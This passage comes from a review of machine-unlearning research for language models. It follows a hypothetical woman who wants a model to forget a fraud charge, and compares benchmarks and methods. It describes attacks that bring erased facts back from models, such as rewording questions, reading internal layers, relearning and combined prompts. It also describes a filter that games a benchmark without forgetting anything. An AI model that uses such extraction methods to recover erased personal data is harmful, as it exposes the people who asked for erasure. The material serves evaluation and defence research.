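Scores improved quickly after that. Zhang and colleagues reported that NPO combined with training on the retain set gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half or more of the authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors.

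*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, August 2026) describes one of the latest methods, which makes the model uncertain instead of pushing down the right answer. At each token of a forget-set answer, BLADE spreads the probability over more of the possible tokens until the uncertainty reaches a set level, then leaves that token alone, so the loss has a lower limit. Before each forgetting step, it takes several training steps on the retain set to repair earlier damage. If performance on the retain set still gets too bad, a penalty rises quickly and comes down only slowly.

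The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, after unlearning 20 authors. PDU is a 2025 method that also sets a limit on damage to the retain set. The overall score is the harmonic mean of utility, 1 minus the right answer's probability, and 1 minus ROUGE.

| Method | Utility | Probability of right answers about forgotten authors | ROUGE on forgotten authors | Overall score |
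|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | 0.435 | 0.047 | 0.339 | 0.617 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.590 |
| SimNPO | 0.597 | 0.842 | 0.734 | 0.255 |
| PDU | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.797 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 |

BLADE and PDU suppressed the answers about 20 authors and left the model as useful as the reference model, which no method in the 2024 tests achieved. On a model with 3 billion weights, PDU did slightly better than BLADE for 10 and 20 authors. SimNPO removed almost nothing, although *Simplicity Prevails* reports that it beats NPO on TOFU. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, so the settings they used may explain SimNPO's poor result.

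But both leading methods have a higher overall score than the retrained reference model, which by definition has forgotten perfectly. The score rewards a model for giving the right answers as little probability as possible, but a model never trained on these authors would still give those answers an average probability of 0.116. Its answers would also share over a third of the right answers' wording, while those from BLADE's model share almost none. BLADE therefore suppresses the right answers well beyond what forgetting requires. If the company used it on Anna, the model might respond to her name so oddly that a user could guess she had asked for erasure.

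BLADE also leaves the original weights unchanged and puts all its changes into small matrices added to them. Anyone who switches these matrices off gets the old model back. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list this as an advantage for debugging and later requests, but it is a serious drawback for erasure unless the company merges the matrices into the weights and deletes the original weights. Even then the forgetting is fragile, since they report that it weakens under relearning (briefly training the model on the forget set again).

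### Facts missing from the forget set

In all these experiments, the forget set lists everything the model learned about each person. Anna couldn't write such a list, because she doesn't know which facts the model learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the list is wrong.

The researchers chose 20 TOFU authors and three groups of five facts about each. The model learned the first two groups but never saw the third. In one experiment, the team used gradient ascent to remove only the first group. After 60 steps, the average probability of those answers had fallen from almost 1 to 0.31. The average fell to 0.62 for the second group, which was about the same people, and to 0.66 for the retain set, which was about entirely different people. Because the second group fell hardly any further than the retain set, the model was getting worse in general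 and not forgetting the 20 authors.

In the second experiment, the team also trained the model to forget the third group, the facts it had never learned. This hardly helped with the facts it did know, whose probability fell to 0.29 instead of 0.31, but the probability of the retain set fell to 0.41 instead of 0.66. Kim and colleagues explain that unlearning one set of answers also damages another when the training steps that would unlearn each set point in similar directions. Steps for facts the model had learned overlapped little with those for the retain set, while steps for facts it had never learned overlapped a lot because they had no specific memory to act on.

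If Anna lists her profession and her practice but not the fraud charge, the charge will probably stay in the model. If she lists everything anyone might have written about her, the company may damage the model without any benefit. Kim and colleagues used plain gradient ascent, the crudest of the methods, so a better method may do less damage to the retain set. But there is less reason to expect a better method to remove facts that nobody listed.

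The CONFS method builds the list of facts to forget by prompting the model for information about a person. It breaks the answers into single facts, prompts the model further about each, and discards facts that don't appear consistently in the answers. Unlearning the resulting forget set brought the model close to the retrained reference on several measures. The method works only for facts the model outputs when prompted, and extraction studies have shown that a chatbot can store much more than appears in its answers.

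### Languages and single facts

Anna's documents are in German, but TOFU is entirely in English. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 fictional actors and directors, 200 each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each has 20 facts, including an address, a phone number and an email address. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues) also includes invented biographies with sensitive information, along with short novels and biographies of real people.

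FAME doesn't show whether forgetting in one language carries over to another, because each actor appears in only one language and Savelli and colleagues report scores for all five languages combined. They cite Choi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily transfer to others. If the company unlearned only German sentences about Anna, it would have to test the model separately with English questions about her.

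Unlike TOFU, FAME also tests whether a model can forget some facts about a person and keep the rest. Anna would need this if she wanted to remove only the fraud charge. Savelli and colleagues scored how closely the wording of answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, refusal training lowered the score for forgotten people from 79.5 to 0.1. When the model had to forget only selected facts, the score fell to 65.4, while the reference model scored 31.3. Apparently, a model learns to refuse whenever a name comes up much more easily than it learns to refuse only some questions about that person.

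The refusals also revealed who was in the forget set. The team ran a membership inference attack, which estimates whether particular text was in a model's training data. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing. The reference model scored 0.50 for forgotten people, but the model trained to refuse scored 0.91, nearly as high as before unlearning (0.94). It answered questions about everyone else and refused only those about the people it was supposed to forget, whereas the reference model guessed. When asked for the birth date of the invented Monica Hughes (21 March 1987), the reference model gave a date in 1984. A model that had unlearned with a variant of gradient difference answered 18 January 1987. The year is still right, but a check for only the exact date would count this answer as a success.

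### Passing the test without forgetting

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Position* that a simple filter can score well on TOFU without any change to the fine-tuned model. The filter searched each question and answer for the full names of the forgotten authors and, if it found one, replaced the answer with an apology. It caught every question when 2 or 10 authors were to be forgotten and 99.7 percent when there were 20, missing one answer that contained only a surname. It never blocked a question about anyone else. The filter works because TOFU pairs contain the author's full name. For Anna, it would be as unreliable as searching the training data for her name.

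Thaker and colleagues also joined two ordinary TOFU questions into one prompt. The first asked for an author born in Astana in 1952, who was in the forget set, and the second for an author born in Accra in 1953, who wasn't. The reference model got the first wrong and the second right, as it should. A model trained to refuse declined to answer either. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to recognize questions about forgotten people, classified the whole prompt as harmless and named both authors. Gradient ascent held up best here, although it does worse on the standard test. The prompt involved no clever attack, and a patient could easily ask a chatbot two questions at once.

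TOFU's invented authors, unlike Anna, also have almost no ties to other people. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured what share of the names in a benchmark's forget and retain sets occur in both. It was between 0.6 and 4.7 percent for TOFU, depending on the size of the forget set, 19 percent for a benchmark made of BBC news articles, and 54 percent for one on private information. BLADE's overall score was about 0.80 on TOFU, 0.54 on the news articles and 0.61 on the private information. These scores combine different measures, so they aren't strictly comparable, but Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that overlap makes the news articles harder.

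Another objection is that the models learned about these authors from neat questions and answers, in a few passes of fine-tuning just before the researchers tried to remove that knowledge. A commercial model would have learned about Anna during its original training, from scattered documents of very different kinds. The experiments with invented biographies showed that the wording and variety of the text change how a model stores a fact, so a method that removes freshly added answers may not remove older knowledge.

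Maini and colleagues concede this but say the limitation is "by design", because fine-tuning lets them control exactly how often the model sees each fact and train a reference model with little compute. Researchers needed such a model to notice that BLADE suppresses answers more than real ignorance would. Despite their criticism, Thaker and colleagues recommend more experiments of this kind for the same reason, with extra question formats that researchers can't see in advance. They also acknowledge that their filter fails TOFU's standard, because a fixed apology looks nothing like a retrained model's answers.

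The defense of testing on invented people is strongest when a method fails. TOFU gives a method the exact forget set, the exact retain set and people with hardly any ties to others, so a method that fails there is unlikely to succeed with Anna. Passing is weaker evidence that a method would work for her, partly because the company would first have to find her twelve documents, a step that Maini and colleagues deliberately left out.

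## Unlearning experiments with real people

Nobody has a complete list of what a model has learned about a real person, as researchers do for an invented author. A model may have learned about the actor Jackie Chan from thousands of web pages, many of them mainly about films or other actors. Researchers also have no retrained reference model to show how the original model would answer if it had never learned about him.

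Facts about real people also concern their relatives and colleagues. One test question asks who co-starred with Chan in the "Three Brothers" films of the mid-1980s. The answer is Sammo Hung and Yuen Biao, so removing this answer from a model also removes a fact about them.

### The RWKU benchmark

Most of these experiments use RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark that Jin and colleagues published in 2024. It lists 200 people with popular Wikipedia pages but doesn't supply the documents a model should forget or those it should retain. In the standard procedure, the model writes about a person and then unlearns what it wrote.

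*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how RWKU tests whether a model has forgotten someone. The model fills in blanks in sentences from the person's Wikipedia page, answers direct questions, and responds to adversarial prompts designed to get around the unlearning. These prompts include role play, questions in other languages, and reversed questions whose answer is the person's name. The score is the share of the right answer's wording that appears in the model's answer. RWKU also tests whether the model keeps closely related facts, called neighbours.

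Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, compared nine methods on 100 of these people. They removed one person at a time, starting from the original model each time. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Consistency-aware editing is the method they developed, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit are other editing methods.

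| Method | Score on the target (lower is better) | Score on neighbours (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.9 | 79.7 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Refusal training | 14.8 | 31.3 |
| Consistency-aware editing | 19.8 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 22.5 | 66.0 |
| MEMIT | 31.9 | 72.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.9 | 75.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 62.4 | 79.5 |

The methods in the table that removed more about the target also removed more about the neighbours. Refusal training worked well on the target but cut the model's score on related facts by more than half. For Anna Brandt, this could mean the model also stops answering questions about her business partner or her street.

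The ideal score on the target may be above zero. The reference model for TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, had never seen the right answers but still reproduced over a third of their wording. RWKU has no such model, so nobody can tell whether a score of 20 means that some knowledge remains or that the method has pushed the score below that of a model that never knew the person.

OPT-OUT, which Choi and colleagues published in 2025, also targets real entities and is explicitly designed to preserve what the model knows about neighbouring entities. Its dataset covers subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4o wrote questions and answers for each paragraph. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tried OPT-OUT on 11 music acts with Llama-3.1-8B. The model's predictions on unrelated text barely changed, but half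 of its answers to questions about the musicians still named them. They were comparing OPT-OUT with their own method, so OPT-OUT's developers might have got better results.

### Asking the model what to forget

Anna can't see what the model has learned about her, so a company might prompt the model for this information instead. The resulting answers contain errors and leave out facts. Kim and colleagues measured both problems on 20 invented authors, for whom they had the complete list of 400 questions and answers the model had learned. They generated forget sets in several ways and used GPT-4o to check which facts matched the list.

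| How the forget set was made | Questions | Share of learned facts it contained | Share of its contents that matched a learned fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model for questions and answers | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| RWKU's procedure | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| CONFS without the consistency check | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| CONFS | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

RWKU's procedure produced ten times as many questions as there were facts and still missed most of the facts. Many of its questions were too general to target a specific fact, such as one about how an author's writing style had evolved. CONFS, Kim and colleagues' method of questioning the model repeatedly, did better mainly because it discarded answers that the model didn't reproduce consistently. It still missed more than 60 percent of the learned facts. That figure somewhat overstates what it missed, because a match required one question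 to cover a whole answer, and CONFS splits answers into single facts. For more than half of the missed items, the forget set contained at least part of the answer.

CONFS also keeps false statements if the model repeats them consistently. This would suit Anna, who presumably wants the company to remove both the real charge and any false conviction the model repeatedly generates.

Kim and colleagues tried unlearning ten real people from RWKU on Llama-2-7B, and the better list made surprisingly little difference with gradient ascent. The score on direct questions fell from 52.1 to 6.5 using text from RWKU's procedure and to 6.0 using CONFS. The score on neighbours fell from 52.3 to about 35 with both. Gradient ascent seems to have damaged a whole region of the model's knowledge, which would hide any gaps in the list. The list mattered more for refusal training, where the score on direct questions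 stayed at 52.5 with RWKU's text and fell to 36.8 with CONFS.

### Building a map from a name

Li and colleagues give another reason not to have people supply their own forget sets. Someone asking for erasure would have to send the company the information they want removed, and an attacker could submit text about someone else. Their method, MAGE, therefore starts from only a name or a short description.

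MAGE prompts the model about the person ten times and extracts the people, places and works mentioned in the answers. Anything that appears in at least two answers becomes a node in a graph. MAGE then prompts the model about each node in connection with the person, and adds what comes up repeatedly. Links that recur more often get more weight. Finally, MAGE follows random paths through the graph, favoring the heavier links, and has the model turn each link into a question whose answer is the person's name, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" for Taylor Swift. Paths that avoid the person provide questions about neighbours, which the company can use as a retain set.

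In a test on one invented author, MAGE recovered the birthplace, birth year, genre, award and some books. It missed the author's gender and the parents' jobs, although the training data mentioned the jobs more often than any other attribute. Asking the model directly for questions and answers recovered the jobs but missed the birth year, the award and the books.

Li and colleagues tested the resulting forget sets on Llama-2-7B with eight famous people. Combined with NPO, the training method that slows down as an answer becomes less likely, MAGE lowered the score on the targets from 67.8 to 33.0, slightly better than the result with OPT-OUT's Wikipedia-based dataset. However, the score on neighbours also fell from 69.0 to 40.4, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 40.6 to 16.6 percent, which would make the model hard for a company to release. Gradient ascent did less damage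 but only lowered the targets' score to 53.7.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the share of correct statements in the forget set from 0 to 100 percent, and the results hardly changed. They suggest that matching the model's own associations matters more than accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the model may mostly learn not to produce the person's name, whatever the question says, because every answer in these sets is that name and MAGE trains only on the answer. This would also explain why false statements seem harmless here. Kim and colleagues found that unlearning facts the model had never learned damaged everything else, but in their experiment those facts were the answers.

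### Editing facts together

Some researchers try to change how the model represents a person, instead of training it against a list of answers. Han and colleagues build on the editing method ROME, which changes one fact by rewriting an entry in an MLP's weights. Erasing a person takes many such edits, which can partly cancel each other out if they are made separately.

Consistency-aware editing takes facts about the person from Wikidata, a public database, and writes prompts about them in several wordings. About 70 prompts per person were enough. For each prompt *j*, it searches for a small change δⱼ to the model's vector *h*ⱼ that makes the model answer "Unknown". It adds a penalty for straying from the other prompts:

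0.05 × ‖(hⱼ + δⱼ) − average of (h + δ) over the earlier prompts‖²

The penalty pushes all the prompts toward a similar internal state. The method then calculates a single change to the MLP's weights:

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of *K* is the pattern of neuron activity at the end of the person's name in one prompt, and *R* contains the intended changes in the MLP's output. *C* summarizes the patterns for 100,000 random facts from Wikipedia, so that the edit disturbs other knowledge as little as possible. The method repeats the edit over several layers.

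The older editing methods more clearly led models to invent answers. When asked what nickname Jackie Chan got as a construction worker in Australia, models edited with three of these methods answered "The Gasman", "The Smiling Assassin" and "The Bodyguard". The model edited by Han and colleagues answered that it could find no information. Anna would be worse off if a company's edit replaced the charge against her with an invented one.

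On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method balanced forgetting and keeping barely better than NPO did (see the table of RWKU results). It did clearly better on the older Llama 3, where it lowered the target's score to 15.9, compared with NPO's 26.2, and scored about the same on neighbours. It also needs less computing power. It is hard to say how much the consistency penalty contributes, because results changed little when Han and colleagues varied its weight from 0.01 to 0.2.

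The edited Llama-3.1-8B leaked more when a question didn't rely on the name in the usual way. Its leakage score was 9.8 on simple questions, 25.9 on reversed questions and 21.4 on questions in other languages. The higher score on reversed questions fits the evidence that models store a fact separately in each direction.

### Making a known name unknown

Models have internal features that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used these features to define a target for forgetting without a reference model. They trained the model until it responded to the person's name as it does to an unfamiliar one.

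To find the features, they compare names from Wikipedia with those of invented authors. A feature that is active for 70 percent of the known names and 20 percent of the unknown ones scores 0.5, enough to pass their threshold of 0.4. Features that favor unknown names by the same margin form a second group. The training loss for each layer is:

sum of max(z + 1, 0) over known-name features + sum of max(1 − z, 0) over unknown-name features

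Here *z* measures how strongly the last token of the person's name drives a feature. A known-name feature with a *z* of 3 adds 4 to the loss. Once *z* falls to −1, the feature adds nothing and the loss stops pushing it down, whereas gradient ascent has no stopping point. The method trains only on the name, so it needs no forget set.

Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on 100 people from RWKU, counting a response as correct only if it contained the exact answer. They stopped training each method before the score on neighbours fell by more than 10 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the target's score fell from 81.1 to 46.8, while the neighbours' score only fell from 83.9 to 83.5. The model therefore still answered nearly half of the questions about the target correctly. Under the same stopping rule, the best version of gradient ascent lowered the target's score to 65.5.

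They then trained each model until it gave no correct answers about 20 people or reached a fixed time limit, and examined the vectors at the end of each name. They converted each vector into its 50 most likely words and counted those related to the person. Gradient ascent left the count almost unchanged even though the model had stopped answering correctly, while the new method lowered it substantially in the middle and later layers. These results are good evidence that gradient ascent mostly hides knowledge, but they don't show that the new method deletes it, because the weights might still supply the facts when a prompt describes the person without the name. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that imitating the response to an unknown name doesn't strictly reproduce a model that never saw the data.

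### ERUF: finding a person's signature

Mahmood and colleagues' Entity Representation Unlearning Framework (ERUF) searches for a direction in the model's activity that is specific to one person. They tested it on 11 music acts, including Beyoncé, Eminem and the band Queen. They collected 604 facts about these acts from Wikipedia and Wikidata and turned them into 5,824 prompts. Some are direct questions about a fact, while others are requests for confirmation or false suggestions.

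They run the prompts through the model, record the activity in its MLPs, average it over the tokens, and put all the measurements on a common scale. The signature is:

d = mean activity on prompts about the person − mean activity on other prompts

The other prompts are mostly about different musicians. If they were about cooking, the signature might capture music in general instead of Beyoncé. The signatures are clearest in the middle to late layers, so the method intervenes there.

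The next step is a small add-on, which Mahmood and colleagues call a capsule. It splits the model's vector into a part that lies along the signature and a part at right angles to it, and changes only the part along the signature. The strength of the change is:

α / (1 + e^(−k(z − τ)))

Here *z* measures how unusually strong the signature is in the current vector, τ (tau) is a threshold of 3, *k* is 1.6, and α starts at −1. At full strength, the capsule cancels the part of the vector that lies along the signature. It works at about 4 percent of full strength when *z* is 1, 50 percent when *z* is 3, and about 96 percent when *z* is 5. A question about cooking should have a low *z* and therefore pass through almost unchanged.

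A capsule works only while it is attached, so anyone with the weights could leave it out. ERUF therefore trains the model to behave as if the capsule were attached. Whenever the capsule activates, the software saves the prompt, the suppressed answer and the original factual answer. It then trains the model to prefer the suppressed answer, with separate penalties for giving the factual answer and for putting any probability on the person's name. Two more loss terms keep the model's behavior on unrelated prompts close to the original. The whole process takes about 15 hours on one graphics card for Llama-3.1-8B.

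This last step changes less of the model than the name "representation unlearning" suggests. The training changes only small matrices added to the attention weights. It leaves the MLPs unchanged, even though ERUF found the signatures there and models seem to store many of their facts there. The method may therefore mainly change how attention retrieves information about a person.

### What ERUF removed

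Mahmood and colleagues measured how often answers contained the person's name. They also measured the probability the model gave to words associated with the person over the first ten tokens of an answer, as a ratio to the original model's probability. They treat this probability as a sign of an internal trace, since it can be high even if the model never writes the words. A ratio of 0.05 means the trace shrank to a twentieth of its original size, and a ratio of 11 means it grew elevenfold.

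| Model | Answers naming the person | Trace compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 0.02 |
| Llama 8B | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.4% | 1.46 |
| Llama 3B | 0.0% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.0% | 6.19 |
| Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 11.03 |
| DeepSeek 3B | 45.6% | 15.39 |

In four models, the names almost vanished but the trace grew, so an auditor who checked only for names would have passed all four. DeepSeek 3B failed on both measures. Mahmood and colleagues think unlearning becomes more stable in larger models. The Qwen results fit this, but Mistral 3B did well and two models with 8 billion weights did badly.

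The results also depend on the capsule's settings. Under two other combinations of τ and *k*, Llama-3.1-8B mostly stopped naming the musicians, but the trace grew, in one run to about 15 times its original size.

The most useful test for Anna uses questions that don't name the person directly. Mahmood and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,474 prompts with nicknames, descriptions, quiz clues, short dialogues and questions in other languages. They counted information as recovered if the answer named the person or contained at least 15 percent of the associated keywords, or if the model assigned enough probability to associated words. The recovery rate fell from 63.89 percent of prompts before unlearning to 20.15 percent after ERUF. It rose with three of the four rival methods they tested.

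| Kind of prompt | Recovered before | Recovered after ERUF |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a profile | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Quiz clue | 79.0% | 15.5% |
| Description without a name | 69.7% | 21.3% |
| Answer in another language | 84.5% | 32.8% |
| Pressure to give a specific answer | 69.7% | 34.1% |

A third of the prompts that pressed for a specific answer still worked, without access to the weights. ERUF was also much weaker when the model had to complete a sentence. On four musicians who are also in RWKU, the score on direct questions fell from 74.2 to 36.2, but the score on filling in blanks fell only from 78.8 to 60.1. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score fell from 90 to 80. If the model had memorized the opening of the newspaper report about Anna, ERUF might not stop it from finishing the sentence.

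The model mostly kept its general ability, although its accuracy fell by about four percentage points on two of eight standard tests. ERUF could also suppress knowledge of other musicians who were not targeted. Mahmood and colleagues rightly call their results "operational evidence", not a formal guarantee of irreversible deletion, and warn that further fine-tuning or a wider search for prompts may recover more of the knowledge.

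### One request after another

Most of these experiments start from a fresh copy of the model for each person. A company would have to keep changing the same model as requests arrived.

Han and colleagues tried this with five people. Everyone they had already erased stayed erased, which they present as a success. But the model also began to lose its knowledge of people whose turn had not yet come, and who in reality might never have asked to be forgotten. When they erased Bruce Lee, the score for Jackie Chan fell from 0.79 to 0.57. When they erased Chan, the score for the next person, listed only as Warren, fell from 0.76 to 0.26. This is a single sequence with five people, so the numbers are rough, but a drop that large is hard to see as harmless.

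ERUF showed a milder version of this effect. Mahmood and colleagues erased five famous people and then five more. After the first round, the model already mentioned the second group in only 57 percent of its answers, down from 80 percent. Angelina Jolie's name dropped from 83 percent of answers to 33 percent before she became a target.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, tested much longer sequences of removal requests, using invented personal, copyrighted and harmful text. When they applied plain gradient ascent to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, its accuracy on what it should keep dropped sharply within 25 requests. They attribute this to the many words that different requests share, since each request lowers the probability of those words again. If hundreds of people asked a company to remove where they live and what they do, the model could become worse at using ordinary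 words for towns and professions.

Their method, FIT, is meant to prevent this in three ways. First, it skips any part of a new request that is nearly the same as part of an earlier one, unless removing that part noticeably changes how well the model predicts the request. The exception is there so that "My name is Alice" doesn't count as a repeat of "My name is Bob". Second, FIT estimates how much the model depends on the text in the request, and trains more gently where the dependence is strong. Third, it changes only the layers that matter most for that request.

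Xu and colleagues tested FIT on up to 300 requests in a row, while most earlier studies stopped before ten, and on models with up to 14 billion weights. They report that the models kept good scores on mathematics and general knowledge. This is encouraging, but the requests included the exact text to remove, which a real person's request wouldn't. Another problem is that FIT compares new requests with earlier ones, so the company has to keep the texts that people asked it to erase, or at least numerical summaries of them.

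### Famous subjects, obscure requests

The real people in these experiments are celebrities. RWKU chose its subjects by how many people read their Wikipedia pages, and ERUF's musicians are some of the best known in the world. By contrast, most people who ask Google to remove links to information about them are private individuals.

Someone like Anna might be easier to erase, because the model holds fewer facts about her and connects them to fewer people. But consistency-aware editing and ERUF take their facts from Wikidata, where a physiotherapist in a mid-sized town is unlikely to have an entry. The company could write prompts from her twelve documents instead, if it managed to find them all. MAGE keeps only what appears in at least two of the model's ten answers, so it would almost certainly miss a charge that appears once in a thousand attempts.

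The method based on unknown names could fail if the model already treats "Anna Brandt" as an unfamiliar name. The training loss is then close to zero from the start, so the method changes almost nothing, even if the model has memorized the newspaper report.

Anna Brandt's name is also a problem because many people share it, whereas there is only one famous Beyoncé. Both consistency-aware editing and the method based on unknown names work on the vector at the last token of a name. None of these studies tested whether a model can forget one private person and still remember another with the same name.

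## Experiments that bring erased facts back

Suppose the company has edited its model, and the chatbot no longer mentions fraud when someone asks about Anna Brandt. Researchers have tried to recover the removed facts from many models in this state. Their methods depend on their access. Anyone can ask more questions. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also read the vectors between its layers, and someone who has the weights can train the model further or compress it. Most of these experiments use open models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

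### Asking in other words

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tried to delete single facts from GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. They used the editing method ROME to make the model answer a question with "dummy". Their main test covered 587 general facts that GPT-J had known, each with a one-token answer. They counted a fact as recovered if the right answer was among 20 candidates.

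Patil and colleagues chose this seemingly generous standard with someone like Anna in mind. If she asked a company to delete her work address, and some method could still reliably produce a list of 20 addresses that included hers, she would hardly consider it deleted.

An attack that used only questions had another model reword each question, then collected GPT-J's answers. It recovered 29 percent of the facts, and 49 percent when they had been erased with MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since 20 attempts at naming a country will often include the right one.

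Including reworded questions in the edit worked as a defense only when the tester used exactly those rewordings. A stronger edit blocked more of the other rewordings, but the model's accuracy on related facts fell by 27.8 percentage points.

Changing the type of question can matter more than changing the words. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, describes a version of Llama-2-7B that they trained to forget the Harry Potter books, using text in which generic terms replaced the names and magic. They released the model so that others could look for leftover knowledge, and Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested it in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). When the model continued passages about Harry Potter, its text showed 77 percent less familiarity with the books than the original model's, as rated by GPT-4. Translating the prompts into Spanish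 or Russian didn't close the gap. Adding a summary or the first lines of the first book to the prompt brought some of the knowledge back.

On short trivia questions, however, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. The training had changed how the model continued stories but had hardly affected how it answered questions. If the company tested its model only by having it continue the newspaper report about Anna, it could also miss facts that questions would bring out. ERUF, a method designed for erasing real people, still leaked information on about a fifth of indirect prompts.

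### Reading the layers

Patil and colleagues recovered more facts when they looked inside the edited model. They converted the vector after each of several layers into words. The deleted answer was often among the most likely words in the middle layers but disappeared before the last layer. Their first test collected the most likely words from these layers, and their second collected the words whose probability rose or fell most from one layer to the next.

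The tests found the right answer for up to 38 percent of the facts when allowed 20 candidates, and for 18 percent when allowed only one. With MEMIT and a different set of questions, the rate for 20 candidates reached 89 percent.

Replacing a fact can leave even clearer traces. When the researchers used ROME to replace the true answer with a false one, the layer tests recovered the true answer more than 99 percent of the time on the main set of facts, but only 21 to 45 percent of the time on the other set. So if the company edited the model to say that Anna had never faced a charge, the middle layers might still produce the word "fraud".

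Patil and colleagues also extended the edit to the middle layers, training them to spread their probability over as many words as possible. When the edit was made with ROME, this reduced recovery of the erased fact from the layers to about 2 percent. But rewording the question still recovered the fact 28 percent of the time, so the defense protected only against the kind of test it was built for.

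Finding an answer in a model's layers is good evidence that the weights still hold it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is gone. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that classifiers trained on a model's vectors can miss knowledge that cleverly worded prompts still draw out.

### Relearning from harmless text

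Someone with the weights can also try relearning, which means training the unlearned model a little further. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, taken from the first three books. Its familiarity with the books returned nearly to the original model's level. But those sentences contained some of the answers, so the model may have learned facts such as who Harry's friends are from the new training.

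Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, therefore used only text that did not contain the answers. In one experiment they made Phi-1.5, a small open model, forget ten invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then retrained it on questions and answers about the same authors, leaving out any that mentioned a particular book by each one. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, the model completed a list of his books with "Tensor Law". After retraining on text that mentioned only the first book, it again gave the title of the second.

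Retraining brought the erased facts back more than 70 percent of the time if the unlearning had been light, and less often if it had gone on longer. Recovery became less likely again after more than 40 steps of retraining.

Retraining on text from outside the forget set can also bring erased facts back. Hu and colleagues made a 7-billion-weight Llama model forget an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on general facts, written by GPT-4, about three characters. The model began reciting parts of the excerpt again. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, retraining on related public articles raised the average rating of an unlearned model's answers from 1.27 to 6.2 out of 10.

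Someone who wanted to find out what the company had removed about Anna could try this with her practice's web page and the charity run results, neither of which mentions the charge.

It might not work, though, because only one document ties her to the charge. Hu and colleagues tested how the strength of a link affects recovery. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony" a set number of times, made it forget the lists, and retrained it on text that always stopped at "Anthony". The model then produced the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times in the lists, in 97 percent of tests if it had occurred five times, in 23 percent if three times, and never if only once. Relearning is therefore a much greater risk for a minister whose name appears beside a scandal in thousands of articles than it is for Anna.

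### Telling recovery from new learning

One objection to all relearning experiments is that they show only that a model can learn. A model that had never heard of Anna would also mention the charge after enough training on the newspaper report.

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. They took 785 facts that are almost no help in guessing one another, such as the years of various 20th-century events. After making Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, they retrained it on 628 and tested it on the remaining 157. If the model regained the 157, it must have held them all along, and the retraining had only undone whatever was hiding them.

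They measured this with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are for the 157 facts that were not in the retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with each of the three unlearning methods tested, when the unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks by no more than 5 percent. In some runs the unlearning was allowed to do far more damage, and most of the facts still came back.

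The test also gives a clear meaning to "removed". Let *Y* be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, and let *U(θ)* be the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger count the fact as removed if the mutual information between the two is zero:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

In Anna's case, this means nobody could work out from the final weights whether the newspaper had reported a charge of fraud or theft.

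They also ran a control with invented birthdays, giving the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of them. It answered at most 31.2 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, so the retraining had taught it almost nothing about the birthdays left out of the retraining.

Unlearning worked much better when the models had learned the birthdays in a round of fine-tuning than when the knowledge was older. The recovery rate stayed high for one method but was below 35 percent for the other two. A model that only guessed would score about the same, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything this test can detect. This confirms the suspicion that tests with freshly learned facts, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for Anna.

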